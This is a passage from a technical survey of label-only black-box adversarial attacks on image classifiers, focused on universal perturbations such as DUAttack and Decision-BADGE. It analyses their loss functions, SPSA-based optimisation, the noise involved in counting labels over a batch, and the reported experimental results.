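Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) later put the noise inside the network. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, they add it to the hidden features, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. Their analysis applies to the test of a new direction at the old distance $r$. To first order, the margin at the queried point is proportional to $r - g(\theta)$, plus a random term from the defense. When the new distance is close to the old one, the random term decides the label. The two distances are always close after a small turn of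 the ray, so the one-query test is especially vulnerable. Nguyen and colleagues tested two label-only attacks, RayS and SignFlip. Neither models the noise the way PopSkipJump does, so the experiments don't show how well the defense would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

Another line of defense exploits the classifier's low confidence near the boundary, where these attacks have to query. On the boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can exceed one half. Chen and colleagues had warned that their attack might fail if a classifier answered "unknown" for low-confidence inputs. *Closing the Gap* (2023) uses this low confidence to defend against attacks such as PopSkipJump, which need many queries near the boundary to find it and estimate its slope.

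## 2018 to 2023: one perturbation for many images and a loss counted over a batch

The attacks described so far start again for every new image. A universal perturbation is a single change meant to make a classifier err on most of the images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017. They built the perturbation from the steps that their earlier attack, DeepFool, takes on many images, which requires full knowledge of the network. Once attackers have such a perturbation, they can add it to a new image without querying the classifier.

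An attacker without inside access can compute a universal perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) still uses this method in its black-box tests. But the target's predicted labels are enough to build one, and in one respect they are easier to use here than in an attack on a single image, because a universal perturbation's success is measured as the fraction of images it fools.

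### A rate has a slope

Take $B$ images $x_1, \dots, x_B$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_B$, and let $c(x)$ be the label the classifier returns for $x$. The share of images that still get their correct label after the attacker adds a perturbation $p$ is

$$A_B(p) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i + p) = y_i\big].$$

This is the batch accuracy loss, which the attacker tries to lower. One value takes $B$ queries.

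Suppose the toy classifier with margin $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ receives a large number of inputs whose margins are spread evenly between $-10$ and 0. A perturbation $p = (p_1, p_2)$ adds $3p_1 + 4p_2$ to every margin, so the share that keep the original label is

$$A(p) = 1 - \frac{3p_1 + 4p_2}{10},$$

as long as this is between 0 and 1. At $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ the share is 50 percent. Moving $p_1$ by 0.1 in either direction changes it to 47 or 53 percent, and moving $p_2$ by 0.1 changes it to 46 or 54 percent. The attacker gets slopes of $-0.3$ and $-0.4$, in the correct ratio of 3 to 4, just by counting labels. For a single input at the origin, no step shorter than 2 changed the label at all.

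Ilyas and colleagues had to add random noise to an image to get a graded score, and the score was informative only very close to the boundary. The images in a batch already lie at different distances from the boundary, so a small change to $p$ nearly always moves a few of them across, and the attacker doesn't need noise or a binary search.

### Pooling boundary distances

One of the first attacks of this kind didn't use the count as its loss. Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, adapted the OPT attack of Cheng and colleagues, which minimizes the distance to the boundary along a ray. They require the perturbation to change the labels of at least a given share $\tau$ of natural images. Used directly as a loss, this requirement is a yes-or-no function, as flat as a single label. So they search over directions $\theta$ and measure how far along each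 one the attacker has to go:

$$h_\tau(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : c\Big(x_i + \lambda \tfrac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \neq c(x_i) \text{ for at least } \tau N \text{ of the } N \text{ images}\Big\}.$$

(The original notation for the share is $p$.) They began with $\tau = 1$, so all $N$ images had to change their labels, and found this loss difficult to minimize. It depends only on the image that needs the largest distance. If five images change their labels at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the loss is 20, and a change of direction that halves the first four distances leaves it at 20.

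Hogan and Kailkhura therefore tried two other losses. ProbAttack uses $h_\tau$ with a share below 1. With $\tau = 0.8$ the five images give a loss of 4, which the same turn halves to 2. NormAttack measures the distance $g_i(\theta)$ for each image separately and takes a norm of the list,

$$h_{\text{norm}}(\theta) = \big\|\big(g_1(\theta), \dots, g_N(\theta)\big)\big\|.$$

With the $\ell_2$ norm, the loss is 20.7 before the turn and 20.2 after it. The norm only ranks directions, and the attacker still has to choose the perturbation's length.

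Each loss has a weakness. An image whose label never changes along the ray makes NormAttack's loss infinite, while ProbAttack's loss can stay finite. But when the ray turns slightly, the change in ProbAttack's loss normally depends on the distance of a single image, the one that completes the required share, whereas the slope of NormAttack's loss depends on all the images. In the example, that single image is at distance 4, so a turn that brings the three nearer images closer but moves this one slightly away raises ProbAttack's loss.

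The rest of the attack is the same as OPT, except that testing each length now takes up to $N$ queries. If a search tests eight lengths, as in the OPT example, computing the loss once for 100 images takes up to 800 queries, while counting the labels at one fixed perturbation takes 100.

### Counting fooled images

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, directly maximized the universal evasion rate, $1 - A_B(p)$, which is the share of images the model mislabels. They point out that the attacker needs only the top label to compute it.

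Co and colleagues avoided having to estimate slopes by searching a very small space. They used Perlin noise, a type of procedural noise, which is a family of formulas that computer graphics artists use to generate textures such as clouds or wood grain. Four numbers controlled the pattern: two wavelengths, the number of layers of detail, and the frequency of a sine wave that turns the result into bands. Bayesian optimization fits a smooth statistical model to the fooling rates measured so far and uses it to choose the next four numbers to try. The attacker can't find perturbations outside the family, but many of the patterns in it fool networks on a large share of images even when chosen at random.

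Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, went back to changing pixels. They call their method, DUAttack, the first universal attack based only on labels, but Co and colleagues and Hogan and Kailkhura had each published one in 2018. It does seem to be the first to update the pixels directly by comparing two counts.

1. The attacker starts with a perturbation of zero and asks for the labels of the clean images.
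2. The attacker takes an identity matrix the size of the image, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and shifts its columns sideways by a random amount, wrapping around at the edge. The ones mark one pixel in each column of the image, in one color channel.
3. The step is $\epsilon Q + 0.9M$, where $Q$ is the shifted matrix, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $M$ records earlier changes. The attacker forms two candidates, one by adding the step and one by subtracting it, and scales both back to the allowed $\ell_2$ norm.
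4. The attacker adds each candidate to all the images in the batch, counts how many labels change, and keeps the candidate with the higher count.

Wu and colleagues chose diagonal changes because repeating them produces stripes, and the first layers of image networks respond strongly to stripes. They found that diagonal changes worked better than random steps. With 500 images and 1,000 iterations, the attack takes about a million queries, and the perturbation can then be applied to any number of new images.

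(The printed pseudo-code contains two slips. It rescales the old perturbation instead of the new candidate, which would undo every step, and it stops when no image is fooled instead of when all are. The accompanying text makes the intended rule for choosing a candidate clear.)

DUAttack uses only which of the two counts is larger, so it treats a step that fools one more image than its opposite the same as a step that fools 50 more.

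### The batch accuracy loss in Decision-BADGE

Yu, Jeon and Hwang (2023), in *Decision-BADGE*, use the size of the difference as well. (They call DUAttack the only successful earlier attack of this kind, which repeats the error about priority.) For each image they compare two one-hot vectors, $y_1$ for the label that the classifier returns for the perturbed image and $y_2$ for the correct label. With $K$ classes, the loss is

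$$L(y_1, y_2) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max(0,\ y_{1,i} + y_{2,i} - 1).$$

If the two labels agree, one entry contributes $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and the others contribute 0, so $L = 1/K$. If they differ, no entry is 1 in both vectors, so $L = 0$. The average over a batch is therefore $A_B(p)/K$, the batch accuracy divided by a constant.

Yu and colleagues derive this loss from the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two vectors differ. For one-hot vectors that number is 0 if the labels agree and 2 if they don't, so the formula measures agreement, the opposite of distance:

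$$K L = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{Hamming}}.$$

This is only a problem of naming, because an attacker who wants errors should lower agreement. The code page for the version published in 2024, AIRLABkhu's *D-BADGE*, still uses the name "Hamming loss".

Their stated objective counts predicted labels that differ from the classifier's labels for the clean images, but their algorithm compares predictions with the correct labels instead. This avoids querying the classifier on the clean images. It also means that images the classifier already gets wrong count as successes from the start and contribute nothing to the search unless a perturbation happens to correct them.

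For a targeted attack, $y_2$ becomes the one-hot vector of the target class, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{target}}(y_1, y_2) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(1 - \max(0,\ y_{1,i} + y_{2,i} - 1)\big).$$

The loss is $1 - 1/K$ for an image that gets the target label and 1 for any other image. When the attacker subtracts two losses, the large constant cancels, leaving the difference in how many images get the target label. With 1,000 classes, this difference will often be zero at first. If one image in 1,000 gets the target label before the attack, 77 percent of batches of 256 contain none.

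### SPSA with the batch loss

Yu and colleagues minimize the loss with SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had used SPSA with scores to break defenses that hide the gradient. The method changes all pixels together. The attacker draws a step $u$ whose entries are $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ at random, evaluates the loss $f$ at $p + u$ and $p - u$, and estimates the slope for pixel $j$ as

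$$\hat g_j = \frac{f(p + u) - f(p - u)}{2u_j} \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_j} + \sum_{k \neq j} \frac{u_k}{u_j}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_k}.$$

Each ratio $u_k/u_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the sum averages to zero over many draws, leaving only the true slope.

In the toy problem at $(0.6, 0.8)$, accuracy is 43 percent after adding the step $u = (0.1, 0.1)$ and 57 percent after subtracting it, so both estimated slopes are $-0.14/0.2 = -0.7$. For the step $(0.1, -0.1)$, the accuracies are 51 and 49 percent, and the estimated slopes are $0.1$ and $-0.1$. Each pair of estimates is badly wrong, but averaging the two pairs gives the true slopes, $-0.3$ and $-0.4$.

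Decision-BADGE begins with $p = 0$ and repeats the following for each new batch:

1. The attacker draws $u$ with $\delta = 0.01$, forms $p + u$ and $p - u$, and brings both to the allowed norm.
2. The attacker adds both to the same images, cuts off pixel values outside the range of the originals, and queries the classifier for $2B$ labels.
3. The difference between the two losses, divided by a constant $\gamma$, is a single number:
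$$g_t = \frac{L(p - u) - L(p + u)}{\gamma}.$$
It is positive if adding $u$ fools more images than subtracting it.
4. The attacker passes $g_t$ to Adam, a standard optimizer that keeps running averages of a slope and of its square. After corrections for the first few rounds, these are $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$.
5. The new perturbation is
$$p \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\left(p + \alpha\, u^{-1}\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \eta}\right),$$
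where $u^{-1}$ has the entries $1/u_j$, $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Yu and colleagues define clipping as $\operatorname{clip}(p) = \epsilon\, p / \|p\|$, with either the $\ell_2$ or the $\ell_\infty$ norm. This rescales every perturbation to exactly the maximum size, even smaller ones, whereas ordinary clipping changes only the pixels that exceed the limit. In the first round, where $p = 0$, the attacker therefore compares two opposite random patterns at full strength.

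### Adam on a single number

When SPSA and Adam are combined, SPSA usually produces a vector with one slope per pixel, and Adam works on that vector. The documentation in thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.spsa*, part of a public attack library, describes this approach. In the printed algorithm of Decision-BADGE, Adam gets only the scalar $g_t$, and the direction $u$ comes in afterwards.

The running average of the squares isn't affected, because all entries of $u$ have the same size and the squared slopes $g_t^2/u_j^2$ are therefore the same for every pixel in either version. Dividing by the square root of this average puts all pixels on a common scale and cancels the constants $K$ and $\gamma$. In the first round it also cancels the size of the difference, since $\hat m_1/\sqrt{\hat v_1} = g_1/|g_1|$, which is 1 or $-1$. In later rounds the difference is measured relative to the usual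 size of earlier ones.

The other running average is the problem. With the printed setting $\beta_1 = 0.5$, and ignoring the correction for the first rounds, it is

$$m_t = \tfrac{1}{2} g_t + \tfrac{1}{4} g_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{8} g_{t-2} + \cdots.$$

The number $g_{t-1}$ records how well the previous direction worked, but the attacker multiplies it by the current, unrelated one. The old terms average to zero, so they don't push the perturbation in a wrong direction in the long run. They do add noise. If successive differences are independent and roughly normal with mean zero, the variance of $m_t$ is

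$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots\right) = \frac{1}{3}$$

of the variance of one difference, and the current term accounts for only 1/4. The correlation between $m_t$ and $g_t$ is then $\tfrac{1}{2}/\sqrt{1/3} = 0.87$, and the two have opposite signs in one round out of six. In those rounds the attacker moves toward the side that has just fooled fewer images. Reaching the same accuracy takes a third more rounds than it would with $g_t$ alone.

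The earlier comparison of signs with true slopes showed that signs require $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ times as many random directions. The same factor holds if normally distributed noise contaminates the differences, because the noise weakens both estimates equally. An attacker who keeps only the sign of each batch difference thus needs 57 percent more rounds than one who also uses its size. With the scalar version of Adam, the advantage of using the size shrinks to about 18 percent.

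The published code may work differently. Its documentation lists Adam as an option but doesn't include it in the basic command, and Yu and colleagues supply separate settings files for Adam, plain gradient descent and two forms of momentum. The documentation doesn't specify whether Adam receives the scalar or the vector. It also describes the random steps as normally distributed, whereas the paper uses $\pm\delta$. Dividing by $u_j$ would be unsafe with normal steps because some entries are almost zero. Uesato and colleagues chose steps of equal size for this reason.

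### What the proofs cover

Yu and colleagues argue that a loss for SPSA should be convex, so that the search doesn't get trapped in a local minimum, and Lipschitz continuous, meaning the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. They offer a proof of each property.

The proof of convexity relies on the loss being made of planes, which have a second derivative of zero. That isn't enough, because a roof is also made of planes and isn't convex. The loss is still convex, because $\max(0, y_1 + y_2 - 1)$ is the maximum of two linear functions, which is always convex. The second proof gives a single term a slope of $(1, 1)$, which has length 1.41, not 1. The claim still holds after dividing by $K$, because the slope of the whole sum then has length at most $\sqrt{2/K}$, or 0.45 for ten classes.

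Both results treat $L$ as a function of the label vectors, as if these could take values between 0 and 1. Neither property carries over to the function that SPSA minimizes, because the attacker controls $p$ and the labels are a step function of $p$. If one image changes its label at a distance of 1 along some direction, its accuracy is 1 at distance 0 and 0 at distance 1.2. A convex function with those values would be at most 0.5 at distance 0.6, but the accuracy there is still 1. Between 0.999 and 1.001 the accuracy drops by 1, a slope of 500, and closer points make the slope arbitrarily large.

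Local minima are therefore possible, even with an unlimited number of images. Suppose 40 percent of the images change their labels when $p$ moves to the right, and the other 60 percent when it moves to the left. An attacker who first moves right gets the accuracy down to 60 percent and then finds no small step that lowers it further, although moving left would have lowered it to 40 percent.

### Why the expected rate is smooth

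SPSA can still work because each batch is a random sample. The difference measured on a batch equals, on average, the difference in the expected accuracy $A(p)$, the probability that a randomly drawn image keeps its correct label. $A(p)$ can be smooth even though each batch gives a step function.

Write $S(x + p)$ for the margin of a perturbed image, which is positive if the attack succeeds. The expected accuracy is the probability that $S(x + p) \leq 0$. A small step $\varepsilon v$ changes the margin by about $\varepsilon\, v \cdot \nabla S$, so it changes the label only of images whose margin is already that close to zero. If the margins have a continuous density $f_S$ around zero, then

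$$\nabla A(p) = -f_S(0)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(x + p) \,\big|\, S(x + p) = 0\big].$$

Expected accuracy falls fastest along the average margin gradient of the images on the boundary, and the slope is steeper when more images are near it. In the toy problem, the density is 1/10 and every margin gradient is $(3, 4)$, so the gradient of expected accuracy is $(-0.3, -0.4)$. Images far from the boundary have no influence, whether or not the attack has succeeded on them.

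The same situation arises in statistics with the maximum score estimator, which fits a model by counting how many yes-or-no outcomes it predicts correctly. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) notes that the count in a sample is a step function, so methods based on its derivatives aren't available. But the expected count is smooth and close to a quadratic near its maximum, as *Local M-estimation with Discontinuous Criterion for Dependent and Limited Observations* (2016) explains for a wide class of such problems. *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016) lists the conditions for the maximum score estimator, including that the data have a smooth density. Because the estimator relies on a count, the error of the best fit shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the usual square root, so halving the error takes eight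 times as much data instead of four. DUAttack, which optimizes a count on a fixed set of images, faces a similar problem.

The rate is smooth only if the images lie at different distances from the decision boundary. For example, it isn't smooth for the digit classifier in the HopSkipJumpAttack tests that turns every pixel black or white, with the cutoff at half brightness. If the original pixels are all fully black or fully white, a universal perturbation that changes each pixel by less than half brightness doesn't change any labels. The rate is then as flat as a single label, however many images the attacker uses.

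Accuracy on a batch of $B$ images can take only $B + 1$ values. For example, ten toy inputs with margins of $-0.5, -1.5, \dots, -9.5$ have an accuracy of 50 percent at $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, and it stays at 50 percent when $p_1$ changes by 0.1 in either direction. The true slope can be measured only over many different batches or in larger ones.

### Signal and noise in one batch

Suppose that two opposite steps differ by 1 percentage point in expected accuracy, and that 3 percent of images get the correct label under one step but not under the other. Then 2 percent favor the better step, 1 percent favor the worse one, and 97 percent give no information. For one image, the difference is $+1$, $-1$ or 0, with mean 0.01 and variance

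$$0.03 - 0.01^2 = 0.0299.$$

The standard deviation is 0.17, or 17 times the signal. Averaging over $B$ images divides it by $\sqrt B$:

| Images in the batch | Possible accuracies | Noise in the difference | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.173 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 17 | 0.043 | 0.23 |
| 256 | 257 | 0.011 | 0.93 |
| 4,096 | 4,097 | 0.0027 | 3.7 |

With 256 images, the two steps produce different results on about eight. The comparison favors the better step about 77 percent of the time, favors the worse one 13 percent of the time and is tied otherwise. Making the signal twice as large as the noise takes about 1,200 images.

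These figures assume that the attacker tries both steps on the same images, as DUAttack and Decision-BADGE do. With a separate batch for each step, chance differences between the batches would add to the noise. At an accuracy of 50 percent, the noise with 256 images would be 0.044, four times as large as with shared images, and the attacker would need about 17 times as many images to compensate.

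Yu and colleagues introduce the batch because an update based on a single decision is noisy, but batches don't necessarily save queries. 256 single-image updates, each with a new direction, use as many queries as one batch of 256. If a difference of one point is typical of all directions, the sum of these updates gives a more accurate gradient estimate because it covers 256 directions instead of one. In this example, the batch needs about 1.85 times as many queries for the same accuracy. This assumes steps so small that $p$ hardly changes during the 256 updates. Batches are more useful if the attacker takes larger steps, has to choose one of two candidates as in DUAttack, or can send many queries at the same time.

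### Random labels

A count also tolerates wrong labels, which can derail a binary search after a single error. Suppose the classifier replaces each label with probability $v$ by one of the other $K - 1$ classes, chosen at random. An image whose label would have been correct keeps it with probability $1 - v$. An image whose label would have been wrong gets the correct one by chance with probability $v/(K - 1)$. The expected accuracy becomes

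$$A' = (1 - v)A + \frac{v}{K - 1}(1 - A) = \frac{v}{K - 1} + \left(1 - \frac{vK}{K - 1}\right) A.$$

The first term is the same for both steps and cancels, so the expected difference is multiplied by $1 - vK/(K - 1)$. With ten classes and 5 percent random labels, this factor is 0.944. With two classes it is $1 - 2v$, the same as for the averaged signs in HopSkipJumpAttack. The factor reaches zero at $v = (K - 1)/K$, where every class is equally likely and the label no longer depends on the image. Below that rate, the average direction of the updates stays correct as long as $v$ is the same for all images.

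Added noise hinders the attacker more than the loss of signal does, because images that would have received the same label at both steps now sometimes receive different labels by chance. In the example above, with ten classes, an accuracy of 50 percent and $v = 0.05$, the standard deviation for one image rises from 0.17 to 0.28, while the signal falls by less than 6 percent, from 0.01 to 0.0094. The attacker then needs three times as many images for the same reliability.

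Some randomness helps the attacker. If a classifier samples each label from its output probabilities, as one of the models in the PopSkipJump experiments did, the expected count is the average probability of the correct class. Every image, even one far from the boundary, then contributes a smooth function of $p$, and the attacker is minimizing an average of scores that the attacker cannot see.

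## 2023: how batch scores compare with single decisions and with true scores

Yu and colleagues tested Decision-BADGE on CIFAR-10. They built each perturbation from the labels of 50,000 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. They then added the perturbation to 10,000 other images and measured the success rate, which is the share of those images whose predicted label changed. They attacked three convolutional networks (ResNet18, VGG19 and MobileNetV2), which scan an image with small filters, and two transformers (ViT-T and Swin-T), which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to each other. Most of the detailed comparisons used ResNet18.

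### Equal updates, unequal queries

To measure what the batch adds, Yu and colleagues varied its size and adjusted the number of passes through the training set so that every run made about 200,000 updates. An update tries two perturbations on every image in the batch, so it costs two queries per image. The query counts below follow from that:

| Images per update | Queries | Success rate | Time in seconds |
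|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 million | 21.03% | 2,931 |
| 32 | 12.8 million | 83.39% | 3,069 |
| 64 | 25.6 million | 86.97% | 4,132 |
| 128 | 51.1 million | 85.99% | 5,485 |
| 256 | 102 million | 87.71% | 8,679 |
| 512 | 205 million | 87.40% | 15,225 |

Single-image updates changed only about twice as many labels as random noise, which changed 10.53 percent on the same network. But the single-image attacker also made less than half a percent as many queries as the attacker with 256 images. The experiment therefore shows that a batch makes each update better, but not that an attacker with a fixed number of queries should use them on batches.

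The step size may also have hurt the single-image run. Yu and colleagues report adjusting the number of passes but don't mention changing the step size, and a step that suits a count over 256 images is probably too long for a single noisy label.

Using more than 64 images hardly changes the success rate. Yu and colleagues chose 256 as a compromise between success and training time, but an attacker who pays per query would do better with 64, which lowers the success rate by 0.74 percentage points and saves three-quarters of the queries. Training time is a poor measure of the number of queries because a graphics card processes many images in parallel. The run with 32 images made 32 times as many queries as the run with one image but took only 5 percent longer.

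The main experiments used 156,000 updates with 256 images each, or about 80 million queries per perturbation. That is 8,000 queries for each of the 10,000 test images. At the rate limit and price quoted earlier for commercial services, one perturbation would take a month and cost about $190,000.

An attacker who only wanted to fool those 10,000 images could use fewer queries by attacking them one at a time. HopSkipJumpAttack kept every change within 8 brightness steps for around 70 percent of CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 queries each, which would be 10 million queries for all 10,000. The networks and limits differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the universal perturbation saves queries only after about 80,000 images. Yu and colleagues leave reducing the number of queries to future work.

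### Four losses, with labels and with scores

Yu and colleagues also replaced the batch accuracy loss with three other losses that compare the classifier's output with the correct label, and ran each version with predicted labels and with scores. Here $q$ is the output vector, $y$ is the one-hot vector of the correct class $c$, and $K$ is the number of classes.

- The accuracy loss is $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \max(0,\ q_i + y_i - 1)$, as before.
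- Cross-entropy is $-\sum_i y_i \log q_i$, which equals $-\log q_c$ because only the correct class has $y_i = 1$.
- The Kullback-Leibler divergence is $\sum_i y_i \log (y_i/q_i)$, where terms with $y_i = 0$ count as zero.
- The earth mover's distance treats the two vectors as piles of earth. It is the least work, measured as amount times distance, that turns one set of piles into the other. If every class is at distance 1 from every other, it equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |q_i - y_i|$.

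An attacker who wants errors lowers the first quantity and raises the other three. These are the mean success rates on ResNet18, with standard deviations:

| Loss | With labels | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.22 ± 0.29% | 72.96 ± 2.99% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 86.72 ± 0.32% | 87.69 ± 0.62% |
| Cross-entropy | 86.73 ± 0.64% | 88.17 ± 0.45% |
| Earth mover's distance | 2.67 ± 0.11% | 73.42 ± 1.72% |

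The first three results with labels are almost equal, and the algebra predicts a tie. The divergence is the same as cross-entropy whenever $y$ is one-hot, since the only remaining term is $\log(1/q_c)$. With labels, $q_c$ is either 1 or 0. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so software usually replaces 0 with a tiny number. If that number is $10^{-7}$, the loss is 0 for a correct label and 16.1 for a wrong one, and the average over a batch is

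$$16.1\,\big(1 - A_B(p)\big),$$

where $A_B(p)$ is the batch accuracy. Some software applies the softmax function to the vector first. With ten classes, the loss is then 1.46 for a correct label and 2.46 for a wrong one, so the average is $1.46 + (1 - A_B(p))$.

The same holds for any loss that takes one value $a$ when two labels agree and another value $b$ when they differ. Its average over a batch is

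$$a\,A_B(p) + b\,\big(1 - A_B(p)\big) = b - (b - a)\,A_B(p).$$

SPSA uses only the difference between two such averages, so the first $b$ cancels. The factor $b - a$ remains, but Adam removes nearly all of its effect, as it does with other constant factors. With the same images and the same random steps, all three versions would produce almost the same perturbation, so the accuracy loss's half-point lead is not a reason to prefer it.

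### Why the earth mover's distance failed

With labels, the earth mover's distance had a success rate of 2.67 percent, a quarter of what random noise achieved, although it should have tied with the other losses. If all classes are equally far apart, it is 0 when the labels agree and 1 when they differ, which is again the error rate. If the distance between classes is the difference between their numbers in the dataset, the loss favors some errors over others, but it is still zero for a correct label and positive for a wrong one.

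Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that this distance measures how much data has to move between two distributions, rather than directly measuring how far apart decisions are. That doesn't explain the result, because one unit has to move if the labels differ and none if they match.

A more likely explanation is that the calculation compared the values in the two vectors and ignored their positions. Some standard functions for this distance treat each vector as a sample of numbers. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) stand for different classes, but both contain one 1 and two 0s, so these functions return a distance of zero. They return zero for any two one-hot vectors of the same length, which leaves the attacker with no difference to guide the attack.

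This would also explain why the loss worked to some extent with scores. After sorting, the scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) differ from (1, 0, 0) by an average of 0.2, so the loss is no longer always zero. But the scores (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), where the classifier is wrong, give the same 0.2. The loss would measure how unsure the classifier is, whether or not it is right. An attacker who makes the classifier less sure also pushes some images across the boundary.

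This explanation is an inference, because the documentation that AIRLABkhu published with the code lists the choice of loss as an option but doesn't define the distances. It also doesn't fit the result exactly, since a perturbation that stayed at zero would change no labels, but 2.67 percent changed. Another possible cause is a reversed sign, which would make the attack look for perturbations that help the classifier, but the same mistake would also have ruined the version with scores.

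### How much the true scores added

The best result was 88.17 percent with scores and 87.22 percent with labels. Yu and colleagues conclude that their attack works at least as well with labels, even though labels carry less information. The gap of about one point looks remarkable because Ilyas and colleagues had needed about 234 times as many queries to attack single images without scores.

True scores help little in this test, partly because the labels of a batch already add up to a graded score. The test's design also hides much of the benefit of true scores. Each update tries one random direction, however precisely the attacker measures the slope along it. An update that uses the exact slope makes only as much progress as $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, updates that use just the correct sign. Better measurements therefore can't reduce the number of updates by much once the batch is large enough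 to get most signs right.

The final success rate also depends little on how fast the attack improves. Cutting the batch from 256 images to 64 doubles the noise in every measurement, but it lowered success by less than a percentage point. After this many updates, the attack seems to be close to the highest success rate it can reach within the limit, so a method that got there in half the time would have much the same final rate.

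Scores should help an attacker most by allowing smaller batches, which the experiment didn't test. In the toy problem with margins spread evenly between −10 and 0, each image's margin differs by 1.4 between the steps $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(-0.1, -0.1)$. An attacker who sees margins learns this difference exactly from a single image. An attacker who sees only labels has to estimate it by counting the images whose labels differ between the two steps. In a batch of 256, that count is about 36, give or take 5.6, which gives the slope to within about 15 percent. On real networks the slopes vary from image to image, so an attacker with scores also needs a batch, but probably a smaller one.

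The accuracy loss did 14 points worse with scores than with labels. This is odd because, if $q$ contains probabilities, the formula reduces to $q_c/K$, the probability of the correct class divided by a constant, and lowering that should work at least as well as lowering a count. The option for scores in the published code is called "use-logits", which suggests that the attack used raw logits. With logits, the loss can fall without any change in the label or the probabilities. For example, if the logits are 5, 3 and 0 and the first class is correct, the formula's terms are 5, 2 and 0. Subtracting 1 from every logit lowers the terms to 4, 1 and 0 but leaves the label and probabilities the same. Cross-entropy functions in common software expect logits, which would explain why cross-entropy had no such problem, though this is also inferred from the option's name.

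### One-sided and two-sided differences

Yu and colleagues compared five optimizers on ViT-T, averaging the results for each over 20 attacks. The optimizers based on SPSA did better than those based on the random gradient-free method, which the first version of the paper used. The random gradient-free method compares the current perturbation $p$ with $p + u$, whereas SPSA compares $p - u$ with $p + u$.

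Part of this advantage comes from the distance between the perturbations. Both methods make two queries per image, but the two perturbations in SPSA are twice as far apart, so for small steps the expected difference in accuracy doubles. The number of images that get different labels also roughly doubles, which roughly doubles the variance of the difference. The noise therefore grows only by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and SPSA needs half as many images for the same reliability.

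The evidence on Adam is inconsistent. The main text reports that SPSA with Adam converged stably but ended slightly below plain SPSA, while the supplement describes it as the highest and most stable of the five. A slightly lower result would be consistent with the noise that Adam adds in the printed algorithm.

### DUAttack, random noise and the white-box baseline

Yu and colleagues reran DUAttack with as many updates and queries as their own attack. On ResNet18, DUAttack reached 85.10 percent and Decision-BADGE 85.88. That gap is smaller than the differences among Decision-BADGE's own results on ResNet18, which range from 85.88 to 87.71 percent in experiments with 256 images. On the transformers, the gap is large:

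| Attack | ViT-T success | ViT-T $\ell_2$ | Swin-T success | Swin-T $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.02% | – | 10.98% | – |
| SimBA (scores, one image at a time) | 23.36% | 117 | 17.86% | 90 |
| White-box universal attack | 48.31% | 368 | 30.91% | 315 |
| DUAttack | 36.19% | 554 | 42.66% | 554 |
| Decision-BADGE | 57.67% | 405 | 65.70% | 428 |

Decision-BADGE may lead because it uses the size of the difference between two counts, not only its sign. But the two attacks also differ in the shape of their steps. Wu and colleagues chose DUAttack's diagonal stripes with convolutional networks in mind. These stripes may affect transformers less, which would produce the same pattern of results however the attacks used the counts.

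The perturbation sizes also differ. With a limit of 10 on each of 3,072 values, the largest possible $\ell_2$ norm is $10\sqrt{3{,}072} = 554.3$. DUAttack's perturbations have almost exactly that norm. Either nearly every value was at the limit, or the rerun scaled the perturbation to a fixed length, as DUAttack's own algorithm does, and some values exceeded 10. In both cases DUAttack had the larger perturbation and still did worse. The number of queries was the same, so it can't explain the difference in running time, 33,012 seconds against 9,890 on ViT-T.

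The original DUAttack experiments suggest that the pattern matters more than the target's answers. On an online digit classifier at Microsoft Azure, the diagonal steps fooled 83.08 percent of images, while random steps with the same counting rule fooled 44.88 percent. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues built one perturbation from the labels of each of five networks and tried all of them on all five:

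| Target | Built from the target's own labels | Built from the labels of VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 77.36% | 77.36% |
| VGG19 | 65.10% | 68.45% |
| ResNet50 | 40.93% | 43.14% |
| ResNet101 | 32.82% | 38.40% |
| GoogLeNet | 34.63% | 36.72% |

On all four other networks, the already available perturbation from VGG16 did better than the one built from the target's own labels with a million queries. Wu and colleagues present these results as evidence that their perturbations generalize across models, and the results do show this. But they also undercut the reason for querying the target directly, which was that perturbations transferred from another network succeed less often.

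Decision-BADGE's perturbations depend more on the type of network. They transferred between convolutional networks with success rates above 40 percent and between the two transformers with rates above 20 percent. From one type to the other, the success rate averaged 10.9 percent, about the same as random noise.

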